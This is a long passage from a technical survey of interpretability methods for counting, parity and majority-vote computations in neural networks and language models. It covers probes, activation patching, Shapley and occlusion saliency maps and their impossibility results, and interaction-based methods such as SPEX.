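Many older or smaller models fail on much shorter inputs. Four studies from 2026 found that probes could often read the correct count even when the model gave a wrong answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* used lists of one repeated word, such as "apple". In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word, where the correct answer was 1 to 3. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) used lists of 3 to 15 items. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked models how many times an animal appears in a passage.

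| Study | Models | Accuracy of the answers | Probe for the correct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* | Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, 1B to 7B | Two of five models right on ten words | R² of at least 0.95 where the wrong answers form |
| Datta and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | Close to the 33% expected from guessing | Above 80% in most layers at the end of the word |
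| Ait Hou and colleagues | Seven chat models, 14B to 72B | 30–89% on lists of common words | Right for 85–96% of the wrong answers |
| Garcia | Pythia, Mistral and Qwen3, 0.4B to 14B | 7% in ordinary text generation with Qwen3-8B | R² above 0.99 |

A high probe score does not prove that a model keeps a tally. In the repeated-word test, each additional word made the prompt one token longer, so a probe might have succeeded by reading the prompt's length. Dai and Fan tested this in their six models by mixing the target item with others. The probes could still read the number of target items separately from the total length.

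The probes also worked only for counts within their training range. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, its estimates leveled off at about 10 and were never right. This makes it less likely that the models represent list length as a single quantity that keeps growing.

The errors often looked systematic. Llama 3.2 1B answered "8" for ten copies of "apple" but correctly answered "10" for ten copies of the digit 1. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer "12". Gemma 2 27B also tended to give an even answer when the correct count was odd. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was almost always too low.

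*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* traced the "8" to one feed-forward network near the end of Llama 3.2 1B. For all the tested lists of 8 to 15 words, the model's leading answer was "12" before this network and "8" after it. Removing the network's output changed some answers but never corrected a wrong one, which is unsurprising because the leading answer was already wrong before that step. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the output of a similar network with an average gave the correct answer for 8, 9 and 11 words but not for 10, 12 or 15.

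Attention maps gave little sign of these failures. The repeated-word study measured how evenly models spread their attention over the ten words, with perfectly even attention scoring about 2.30. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which miscounted, scored 2.05, almost the same as the 2.04 for Qwen 2.5 3B, which counted correctly.

A word could also receive high attention without changing the answer as it should. When the study replaced the fifth of ten copies of "apple" with "banana", Qwen 2.5 3B gave "banana" two to four times as much attention as an average "apple" in 10 of its 36 layers, but its answer was still ten apples. A person looking at those layers could reasonably conclude that the model had detected the odd word and left it out of the count.

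In the letter-counting task, no attention head had a pattern that explained the answer. Datta and colleagues patched activations between pairs of questions, such as how many a's are in "apple" and how many are in "ada". Copying the output of any one attention layer generally restored less than 5% of the preference for the correct answer, so the relevant information seems to be spread over many heads. The last layer then raised the probability of "1", Qwen 2.5 3B's usual answer, by about 30%.

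Garcia proposes a geometric explanation: the models store the count in a direction that hardly affects the output layer. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine similarity between the count direction and the output vectors for numbers was 0.016, compared with 0.013 for a random direction and 0.115 for a probe for the token the model was about to write. Similarity was also low in the last five of the model's 36 layers, where little computation remains to correct it. Low similarity in an early layer would not mean much on its own, since Claude's boundary heads can align vectors that start out far apart.

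Garcia retrained only the output layer's vectors for the digits 1 to 9. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose a digit, but was 0% when it could write any token. A small trainable addition to the attention weights reached 83.1% accuracy in ordinary generation on a mix of counting and addition tasks. So the mismatch at the output layer seems to be only part of the problem, and earlier layers also seem to fail to move the count to where it is needed.

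### Why the studies disagree

These studies place the failure in different parts of the model, partly because they test different tasks. Each copy of a repeated word is usually one token, so the copies have separate positions in the input. Letters are inside tokens, so the model has to recall a word's spelling to count them. This may explain why Datta and colleagues found that the count became harder to read between the end of the word and the point where Qwen 2.5 3B answered, while the repeated-word study found it readable almost throughout.

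Where counting fails also depends on length. For lists of up to 15 items, the probes usually found the correct count, and much of the error arose in later processing. For the long strings used by Dai and Fan, the exact count was no longer readable past the model's limit. Many errors on short lists may therefore occur because the model represents the count but fails to output it, but this explanation fits the sharp limits of current models much less well.

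Models also differ on the same task. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late feed-forward network. This corrected about 20 to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of odd-to-even mistake. Similar errors therefore need not have the same cause. A change that corrects selected errors can also make a model worse overall. In Qwen 2.5 32B, this one corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

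A simpler explanation for the disagreement about written reasoning is that the studies used different kinds of items. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked three models to list the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. The words in each list differed from one another, so the list showed how far the model had got. The identical letters used by Dai and Fan do not mark position in this way.

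### When attention shows what is counted

Attention maps are more informative when the model has to find separate items in a long text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 records, such as audit scores for cities, through unrelated text. They compared 12 pairs of models or settings, each with one that used written reasoning and one that did not.

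Without written reasoning, median accuracy in 1,000-token passages was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, across passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

When Qwen3-8B answered immediately, some of its heads spread their attention over most of the records. Shan and colleagues switched off 32 of these heads at the point where the model answers, which changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number. Switching off random heads from the same layers changed it by 4.0%. In Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 24.7% and 6.0%. The attention maps correctly showed that the records were the source of the count.

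But the maps did not show how well the models kept count. The activations for successive records overlapped, and a classifier correctly identified a record's position in the sequence only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma.

A linear probe predicted this running number fairly well (R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma), but pushing the activations at the last record along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer. An earlier study of language models and vision-language models (which also take images) by Hasani and colleagues reported success in steering counts. The results may differ because that study used repeated items, while Shan and colleagues used records scattered through a long text.

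When the models reasoned in writing, they listed the records one at a time, and their attention maps became easier to read. Just before a model wrote each record, certain heads attended mainly to that record in the passage. In one example, a single head gave the correct record about 90% of the attention it gave to all records. When Shan and colleagues switched off these heads, the rate of failure to write the next record rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and about 7 when they switched off random heads.

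The models' progress through the list was stored in the activations as well as in the attention. For example, when Shan and colleagues replaced the activations for the fifth record in a model's written list with those from the sixth, the model tended to skip the sixth record and write the seventh next. In 30 such tests per model, with several starting points, Qwen skipped a record 24 times and Gemma 21 times. Without the swap, the same skip occurred in none of the tests in Qwen and two in Gemma. The copied activations also contained information about the record itself, so the model may have been relying on the last city it wrote as well as a count.

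Once a list was complete, the models no longer needed the original passage. Erasing the activations for the records in the passage left accuracy unchanged, at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Erasing the activations for the written list reduced accuracy to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma. An analyst therefore needs the map of each step to learn which records a model counted, as with parity computed in written steps.

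## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In several of the cases, every yes vote, 1 or matching token got the same Shapley value, whichever rule the network followed. This follows from three properties that many saliency methods share, so a more accurate method with the same properties would produce the same map.

### Why interchangeable positions get equal scores

Suppose we start from a baseline x′ and restore the n positions to their values in the input x, one at a time. Suppose that k of the positions are interchangeable, so restoring any one of them has the same effect as restoring any other, whichever positions have already been restored. Assume also that restoring any of the other n − k positions never changes the output.

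A saliency method respects these facts if it gives interchangeable positions equal scores (symmetry) and gives positions with no effect a score of zero (the dummy property). If the method is also complete, its scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). Let a be the score that the k positions share. Then

k·a + (n − k)·0 = f(x) − f(x′), so a = (f(x) − f(x′))/k

The right side contains only k and two outputs. If the outputs differ, the map shows only which positions took part. If they are equal, as for parity on a string with an even number of 1s, every score is zero and the map doesn't identify those positions.

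The formula omits the rule's outputs when only some of the k positions are in place. For a yes-or-no rule, these outputs can form any of 2ᵏ⁻¹ patterns. With three 1s there are four patterns, and four of the rules that shared a map in the parity example each produce a different one.

| Rule for a five-bit string with three 1s | Output with 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the 1s restored | Scores if the 1s return in one fixed order | Shapley values of the 1s |
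|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| More 1s than 0s | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| At least two 1s | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| At least one 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

Restoring the 1s in one fixed order distinguishes the four rules, because each 1's score is the change in output when it is restored. Shapley values average these changes over all orders. Across those orders, each 1 comes first, second and third equally often, so it gets a third of the total under every rule, and the scores no longer distinguish the rules.

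*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) describes the same loss in terms of interactions. It splits a function into the effects of single inputs, pairs and larger groups, and a Shapley value divides each group's effect evenly among its members. For the parity of three 1s, each 1 has an effect of 1 alone, each pair an effect of −2, and the group of three an effect of 4. Each 1 belongs to two pairs, so its score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 4/3 = ⅓. For "at least one", the corresponding effects are 1, −1 and 1, and the score is again 1 − ½ − ½ + ⅓ = ⅓.

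### When a premise fails

A map can reveal more about the rule if one of the premises does not hold.

**The positions are not interchangeable.** Suppose a committee has a chair with two votes and two other members with one vote each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. If everyone votes yes, the chair's Shapley value for the answer is ⅔ and each other member's is ⅙. The map correctly shows that the chair's vote counts for more, but it exaggerates the difference. A map of the score, which is the number of yes votes, would give ½, ¼ and ¼.

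With a fair-coin baseline, the 0s affect the scores too. An order-invariant function gives every 1 the same score, a, and every 0 the same score, b, and completeness fixes only the total k·a + (n − k)·b. One of the two scores can therefore still vary with the rule, which is why this baseline separated functions that a baseline of zeros did not. Enouen and Liu warn that a baseline of zeros easily hides interactions between bits, because many bits already hold the baseline value. They suggest coding the bits as +1 and −1 instead.

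**The method is not symmetric.** For example, a map based on one fixed order reveals the rule to someone who knows how to read it. But for a majority vote, it gives all the credit to the yes vote that tips the result, and the order determines which vote that is. Sarpong and Commey note that Guided Integrated Gradients, which adapts its path to the model's gradients, also loses symmetry.

**The method is not complete.** Occlusion still gives the k positions equal scores, but each score is the output with all k in place minus the output with k − 1 in place. The second output is one of those the formula omits, which is why occlusion could separate some of the rules in the parity example.

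Approximate methods can also fail to show which positions took part in a computation. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) reports how often the top-scoring inputs were exactly the relevant ones. For XOR, this happened on 69% of strings with one Shapley method but only 2% with KernelSHAP. B-ReX succeeded on every XOR string, but its success rate fell to 64% when an AND gate joined two XORs.

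Equal scores also give no basis for ranking the inputs, so chance differences in training can decide the order. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. One of these properties is stability across retraining.

### Why a score may not predict the effect of a change

The symmetry result is about identifying a rule, but a user may have a simpler question, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as a hypothesis test. The user sees the map for one input and must decide between two descriptions of the model near that input, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls.

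The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose a test recognizes every rising model with probability at least p and every falling model with probability at least q. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a rich enough class of models, p + q cannot exceed 1. Flipping a coin without looking at the map already reaches this limit, since p and q are then both ½.

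An example with one feature shows why. The feature is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Model A outputs the feature's value. Model B's output rises faster from 0, reaches 1.1 when the feature is 0.9, then falls to 1 when the feature is 1. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's, and the gradient shows this difference because it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

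The general proof works the same way. For any behavior near the input and any score, it constructs a model that has both by adjusting the output between the input's neighborhood and the baseline. The class of models must be rich enough to include these constructions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are. But on linear models, most attribution methods correctly predict the effect of a change.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from Shapley values, which satisfy both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they describe it as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

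The theorem as stated also requires continuous features, so it does not directly cover bits. A bit has only two values, so if the input holds one and the baseline the other, there is nothing in between to adjust. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete features with "more than a few distinct values". For a model with a single bit, the score does answer the question, because completeness makes it equal to the change in output when the bit flips.

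With two or more bits, Shapley values can still mislead when the bits interact, as parity's blank maps did. The problem also occurs with continuous features. Létoffé and colleagues reproduced the misleading scores of their two-bit example in a model whose two features range from 0 to 2.

The theorem describes the worst case, and trained models might be easier to read. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they proved that for one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, with a random coefficient a, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time under mild conditions. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. They asked whether increasing a feature raised the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually responsive to that feature.

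Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images all the methods performed close to random guessing. The image tests were about individual pixels, which people rarely examine, so the results on tables are more relevant to ordinary use. The table results suggest that the limitation described by the theorem applies to real networks, at least for questions about small changes.

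### When an explanation narrows down the function

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly whether an explanation adds anything to what the user already knew. The user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its output for one input. The explanation narrows this class to the functions that would have produced the same output and explanation. The explanation is informative if this smaller set is also less complex.

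The measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity. Draw n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ and give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by flipping a coin. The complexity of a set of functions F is the average, over many such draws, of

max over f in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match any labels has complexity 1, and a set with only one function has complexity 0.

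An explanation can exclude some functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree, for example, splits the input space into boxes and gives one output in each, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at one input therefore excludes only the trees with a boundary exactly at that input, and the remaining trees can match random labels as well as the full set could.

The table summarizes the main results. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above $50,000", together with the share of inputs satisfying that rule that get the same answer as the original input. A counterfactual is another input that gets a different answer.

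| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for | Guarantee that restores information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, all polynomials, linear functions with tiny wiggles | Linear functions, polynomials of limited degree and size, functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly | The gradient changes slowly within a stated distance, if gradients are bounded |
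| Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth, sums of such trees with one feature each | Trees of limited depth, functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid | None proved |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth | The rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth | No closer input gets a different answer |

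The result for Shapley values is the most surprising, because Shapley values use outputs from a large part of the input space. But a Shapley map depends only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. When features are continuous, a random input almost never shares an exact value with that input, so a deep enough tree can produce the required map and still have almost any outputs elsewhere.

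This argument does not apply to bits, because only the opposite of a string differs from it in every position. The grid result is more relevant, because a function of five bits is like a function that is constant on each of 32 cells. Günther and colleagues prove that Shapley values are informative in this setting, provided the data cover every cell. Their proof uses only completeness, which means that the output minus the sum of the scores is the average output. Functions with that average cannot match every set of labels.

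An informative map can still be consistent with a great many functions. About 2.1 billion yes-or-no functions of five bits output "yes" for 10110. A Shapley map for this input that uses a baseline of zeros and assigns ⅓ to each 1 narrows them to about 168 million. Reporting only the baseline output, with no map, would halve the original number. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not measure how much information an explanation provides.

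The guarantees in the last column are more useful for votes. An anchor with no exceptions corresponds to a sufficient set, such as any 501 yes votes in a committee of 1,001. The counterfactual guarantee is useful too. With 520 yes votes, reversing the majority takes 20 changes. A guarantee that fewer than 20 changes cannot reverse the answer rules out parity, because one change is enough to reverse parity. However, someone has to establish the guarantee, and Günther and colleagues note that practical counterfactual methods search for a nearby input without proving that it is the closest.

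They also argue that current explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for audits and for the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. Their theorems support this where nothing limits the class of possible models. A developer who can prove that a model is simple or stable near an input has a better case for using such explanations.

### Can many maps together identify a function?

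All these results concern a single map, but an analyst can collect thousands. For a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that recovers an equivalent network from roughly h·log h gradients and outputs. With outputs alone, the number of queries has to grow in proportion to h times the number of inputs to the network.

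Such a network is linear except where a hidden unit switches on or off, so the algorithm moves along a random line and searches for places where the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) on one side of such a place and (3, 1) on the other. The hidden unit that switches there contributes (2, 0) if it is on where the gradient is (3, 1), or (−2, 0) if it is on where the gradient is (1, 1). After finding every unit this way, the algorithm uses a few more outputs to determine which side each unit is active on. In experiments on two image datasets, a simpler method that fitted a new model to the gradients needed far fewer queries than one that used predictions.

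This does not contradict Günther and colleagues, who say that their negative results hold for any number of maps. Those results apply to very large classes of functions, whereas Milli and colleagues assume one hidden layer with linearly independent units. Milli and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to networks with one more layer, so it does not cover transformers.

A similar difference explains an apparent conflict over additive models, which sum separate functions of each feature. Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data and trusting Shapley values if that model is as accurate as the original. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that a single Shapley map is not informative even for additive models, if the summed functions can be arbitrarily complicated. Enouen and Liu's proof relies on many maps, because it uses the Shapley values for every value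 that each feature can take.

For bits, many maps can identify any function at all. Start with a string of zeros and turn on the 1s of a target string one at a time. The occlusion score of each newly added 1, with a baseline of zero, is the output after the step minus the output before it. Adding these scores gives the target's output minus the output for all zeros. For 10110,

f(10110) − f(00000) = (score of position 1 on 10000) + (score of position 3 on 10100) + (score of position 4 on 10110)

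For parity, this is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The same steps work for every string, so the occlusion scores on all strings determine the function up to a constant, which is its output on the all-zeros string. If the function outputs both 0 and 1 and nothing else, the scores determine the constant too. The only yes/no functions the scores can't distinguish are "always yes" and "always no".

*Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) gives a geometric picture of this. Each string is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, each output is the height at that corner, and each occlusion score is the difference in height along an edge. Together, the differences determine all the heights up to an added constant. Computing a position's Shapley value involves replacing that position's differences with the closest set that some assignment of heights could produce, and discarding the remainder.

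The objection is therefore correct in principle, but it would take an enormous number of maps, since there are about a million strings of 20 bits and more than 10³⁰¹ of 1,001 bits. The maps also add nothing to the outputs used to calculate them, because anyone who has computed the occlusion scores on every string already has the model's answer to each one. The same is true of complete methods, because each map's scores add up to the output minus the baseline output.

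Knowing more about a function can greatly reduce the number of occlusion scores needed to determine it. If a function of 1,001 bits is order-invariant, its answer depends only on the number of 1s. An analyst can then start with a string of zeros and change them to 1s one at a time, and the resulting 1,001 occlusion scores determine the function up to an additive constant. But those scores cannot confirm that order doesn't matter, which requires other tests, such as rearranging the bits.

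Occlusion and Shapley maps are implementation invariant, so even a complete collection of them cannot distinguish two algorithms for the same function. The networks that Milli and colleagues studied are unusual because, under their assumptions, the function nearly determines the weights of the hidden units. Recovering the function therefore also reveals how the network computes it. This is not true of transformers in general, as the two algorithms for counting tokens show. Attention maps can differ between algorithms, but in Chiang and Cholak's parity network they are the same for every string of a given length, so collecting maps for more strings of that length adds no information.

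### The cases side by side

The cases differ mainly in how far a single position can determine the answer. In votes, parity and counts, many positions have the same role, so the symmetry result applies to at least some maps. Bracket matching and counting scattered records depend more on particular positions, so a map or a changed token can indicate which ones matter.

In the table, "constant" means that the attention map does not vary with the input. The other two failures occur when different functions produce the same map and when different algorithms for the same function do.

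| Case | Attention map | Map of the input | Failure | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | Uniform in the hand-built network | Equal scores for yes votes, but often blank if it explains the answer | Constant; different functions | Who voted yes and whether some votes count for more, if the map explains the score |
| Parity | The same for every string of a given length in the hand-built network | Equal scores for the 1s, or blank | Constant; different functions | That every bit matters, if the analyst also flips the 0s |
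| Logic gates | Irrelevant inputs often outrank needed ones | The same problem with every method tested | Mostly inaccuracy; different functions even when exact | The needed inputs of a single gate, with exact scores and a suitable baseline |
| Counting each token | Uniform, or highlights matching tokens | Equal scores for the counted tokens | Different algorithms | Which tokens count, if the map explains the number |
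| Balanced brackets | Stack-like, uniform or neither, depending on the network | The open bracket that determines the answer | Constant in the uniform network; different algorithms | The decisive bracket, by changing tokens |
| "None" and "every" | No entry for a word missing from the text | Blank, or small scores everywhere | Different functions | The evidence for each item that is present, if the analyst checks items one at a time |
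| Counting in language models | The last line break, or the records that the model counts | Depends on whether the analyst replaces or deletes a token | Different functions, since models that count correctly and incorrectly can have similar attention | Where the model gets the line width and which records it uses |

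## Tools that can recover these computations

Occlusion maps for every input string would identify the function a model computes, but so would the model outputs used to calculate them. It is often simpler to test the model directly on inputs chosen to distinguish between the rules it might be following. Such tests can recover the function, but recovering the algorithm requires tools that examine the network's internals.

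### One query for each count

An order-invariant function of n bits depends only on the number of 1s, which can be anything from 0 to n. An analyst therefore needs just one string for each possible count, or n + 1 queries in total. Six queries are enough for five bits:

| Question | 00000 | 10000 | 11000 | 11100 | 11110 | 11111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More 1s than 0s | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
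| Odd number of 1s | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| At least two 1s | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| At least one 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each of the 64 order-invariant yes-or-no functions of five bits gives a different row of six answers. The row also shows the threshold, which saliency maps omit. These six queries would have exposed GPT-5.2's parity error, because they include 11000, which it got wrong.

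For 1,001 bits, the test takes 1,002 queries. If adding 1s can only change the answer from "no" to "yes", repeatedly halving the range finds the threshold in about ten queries. But this shortcut fails for parity. The search would start with a "no" for zero 1s and a "yes" for 1,001, and end with a "no" for 812 and a "yes" for 813. The analyst would report a threshold of 813, although an input with 811 would also get a "yes".

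Both versions assume that order doesn't matter. Shuffling tests this by rearranging the bits at random and checking whether the answer changes. For example, a rule that positions 1, 3 and 4 must all be 1 looks like a test for at least four 1s on the six strings above. Under this rule, the answer is "yes" for 10110 and "no" for the other nine strings with three 1s, so a single random rearrangement of 10110 changes the answer 90% of the time. Rearranging a string with two 1s never changes the answer, because it is always "no". The analyst should therefore shuffle strings with many different numbers of 1s.

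Shuffling a string can't prove that the order of its bits never affects the model's answer. If 300 random rearrangements all get the same answer, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the string's arrangements get the other answer, but the test can still miss rare exceptions. For example, a model that reversed its answer whenever the first 20 bits matched a particular pattern would do so on only about one in a million random strings.

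These tests suit votes, checklists and lists of items, but not ordinary prose, where rearranging the words changes the meaning. They cover only the lengths and formats the analyst tries, and format made a large difference when language models counted items.

### Scores for groups of positions

When order matters or the analyst has no short list of rules, interaction scores can show which positions act together. With a baseline of zeros, the interaction score of a group is the effect of restoring the whole group, minus the interaction scores of all the smaller groups inside it. For parity, a group of t 1s has a score of

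(−2)ᵗ⁻¹

For the input 10110, the three single 1s contribute 3, the three pairs contribute −6, and the one group of three contributes 4. The total is 1, the correct output.

Groups of every size have scores too large to ignore. A string with twenty 1s has more than a million groups of 1s, and the group of all twenty has a score of −524,288, even though parity only outputs 0 or 1.

Scoring only single inputs and pairs can again give different computations identical maps. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe as an extension of Shapley values to groups, sets a maximum group size and divides the effects of larger groups among the groups of that size. With a maximum of two, parity and "at least one" both give each 1 in 10110 a score of 1 and each pair of 1s a score of −⅔. Majority and "at least two" both give each 1 a score of 0 and each pair of 1s a score of ⅓. The scores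 show the output when only one 1 is present, but not when two are.

A Fourier representation can be much shorter. It writes the model's output as a sum of parities, one for each group of positions:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T)

Here S is the set of positions that keep their original values, and F(T) is the weight of the parity of group T. For 10110, parity has only a constant of ½ and one term of −½ for the group of all three 1s. In general, the parity of n 1s has a constant and one term of order n, meaning it covers all n positions.

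The table compares the two kinds of score for the four order-invariant rules that shared a Shapley map. Each cell gives the scores of a single 1, a pair and the group of three.

| Question about 10110 | Interaction scores, baseline of zeros | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s | 1, −2, 4 | 0, 0, −½ |
| More 1s than 0s | 0, 0, 1 | −⅛, ⅛, −⅛ |
| At least two 1s | 0, 1, −2 | −¼, 0, ¼ |
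| At least one 1 | 1, −1, 1 | −⅛, −⅛, −⅛ |

Either column separates all four rules. The Fourier terms also explain parity's blank maps. Butler and colleagues list a formula that calculates Shapley values using only the terms for groups of odd size. When an input has an even number of 1s, parity's only non-constant term is for a group of even size, so the formula leaves it out and every Shapley value is zero.

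The Fourier representation is sometimes longer than the set of interaction scores. A rule that requires 20 bits to all be 1 has a single nonzero interaction score but more than a million Fourier terms, each about a millionth in size. But Fourier terms are less sensitive to noise, because each is an average of the model's outputs with some signs reversed. If the outputs are off by up to 0.01, a Fourier term is off by at most 0.01. An interaction score adds and subtracts the outputs without averaging, so the score for 20 positions could be off by more than 10,000.

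### How SPEX finds groups in long texts

Exact interaction scores quickly become impractical to compute as the number of input positions grows. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the direct formula for one leading index requires the model's output for every subset of positions, or about a million runs for 20 positions. SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, handles about 1,000 positions by assuming that only a few Fourier terms are large.

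SPEX runs the model on versions of the text with different words masked. It arranges the masks in batches of 256 so that a Fourier transform of each batch sorts the terms into 256 bins. Each bin contains the sum of many terms, but if large terms are rare, most bins contain at most one large term.

SPEX then works out which group each large term belongs to. It repeats the batch with some positions switched between masked and unmasked, because switching a position reverses the sign of every term that includes it. For the parity of 10110, switching one position at a time reverses the term's sign at positions 1, 3 and 4 but not at 2 or 5, so the group consists of positions 1, 3 and 4.

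For a text of 1,000 words, switching one position at a time would take 1,000 repeats. SPEX needs about 50 because it switches combinations of positions, chosen with an error-correcting code (a technique for repairing corrupted digital messages). It then subtracts the terms it has found and searches the bins again. With three sets of batches, SPEX runs the model about 38,000 times.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a model that classifies movie reviews and on Llama-3.2-3B, which answered questions about longer texts. SPEX predicted the models' outputs on masked texts up to 20% more accurately than methods that score one word or sentence at a time. In one example, the answer depended on three of 128 sentences, and the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the same three sentences that human annotators had marked.

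Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study an error by GPT-4o mini. In an altered version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. A single-word map attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues took as a sign that the model was responding to the original puzzle. Their explanation is plausible, but rewording the story without changing the facts would test it more directly.

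The accuracy figures come from texts with about half the words masked at random. A good score therefore shows that SPEX predicts how a model handles masked text, which may differ from how it handles intact text.

SPEX can also miss a long parity. In these experiments, its recovery guarantee covered groups of at most five positions, and fewer if the outputs were noisy. A parity of 20 positions has only one large term, but that term involves all 20 positions. Raising the limit to 20 would require about four times as many runs.

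ProxySPEX, developed by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It trains decision trees to predict the model's output from the mask, then calculates the Fourier terms from the trees. It builds each tree one split at a time, splitting on the position that most improves the predictions. For a pure parity, splitting on any single position doesn't improve the predictions, so the first split is a guess. In a simulation with ten random groups of five inputs and no smaller groups, the trees performed poorly. They work better on language models because, as noted for the logic gates, strong interactions there usually contain strong smaller groups.

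Interaction scores are also harder to read than a map. ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to describe a model's response to a single review or captioned image. *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) points out that a negative score for two features can mean either that they substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. Both "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ but not x₂" have a pair score of −1. The single-feature scores distinguish these two rules, since x₂ scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so a report should give both single and pair scores.

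### Attribution to other units

Sometimes a saliency map hides a computation because it divides the input into the wrong units. Suppose a model monitors a machine with 1,000 vibration readings per second and raises an alarm if the vibration has a strong component at 50 cycles per second. Each reading contributes little, so a saliency map of the readings would show only a faint ripple. An analyst can instead rewrite the readings as a sum of waves and remove one frequency at a time. Almost all the credit then goes to the 50-cycle wave.

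This conversion takes little compute, but the units must suit the computation. If the model were detecting a single spike, the map of the readings would be clear and the map of frequencies would be spread out, because a spike contains every frequency. For a vote, the natural unit is the number of 1s, and a graph of the output against that number gives the same information as the count queries.

The units can also be parts of the network. Sarpong and Commey mention a method that assigns Shapley values to neurons or filters, and Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They switched off random sets of 96 heads from three neighboring layers 5,000 times and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU. Removing heads based on the results consistently left a more accurate model than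 removing them based on single-head scores.

These scores identify heads that matter together, but not what the heads compute. A head that averages votes and one that copies a name could score the same. The symmetry argument applies to heads as well as positions. If several heads are interchangeable, Shapley values divide the credit equally among them, whatever rule combines their outputs.

### Probes, patching and circuits

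Probes test whether an analyst can read a quantity from a network's activations. They require access to those activations and examples labeled with the correct value, but they usually take little compute to train. Their main weakness is that a quantity may be readable from the activations even if the network doesn't use it.

In Chiang and Cholak's parity network, for example, a probe could recover k, the exact number of 1s, from the final vector at the start token. But changing k/n in that vector would not affect the answer, because the output layer ignores it.

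Networks keep unused information because each position carries its earlier vector forward and because a layer can compute something that only some later tasks need. An analyst also needs to control for related quantities, such as prompt length in the counting tests.

Activation patching tests whether a quantity is used, but the result depends on where the analyst applies the patch. In the first layer of the parity network, attention gives every position the same count. For 10110 that count is 3. Suppose an analyst replaces it with 2 before the feed-forward network:

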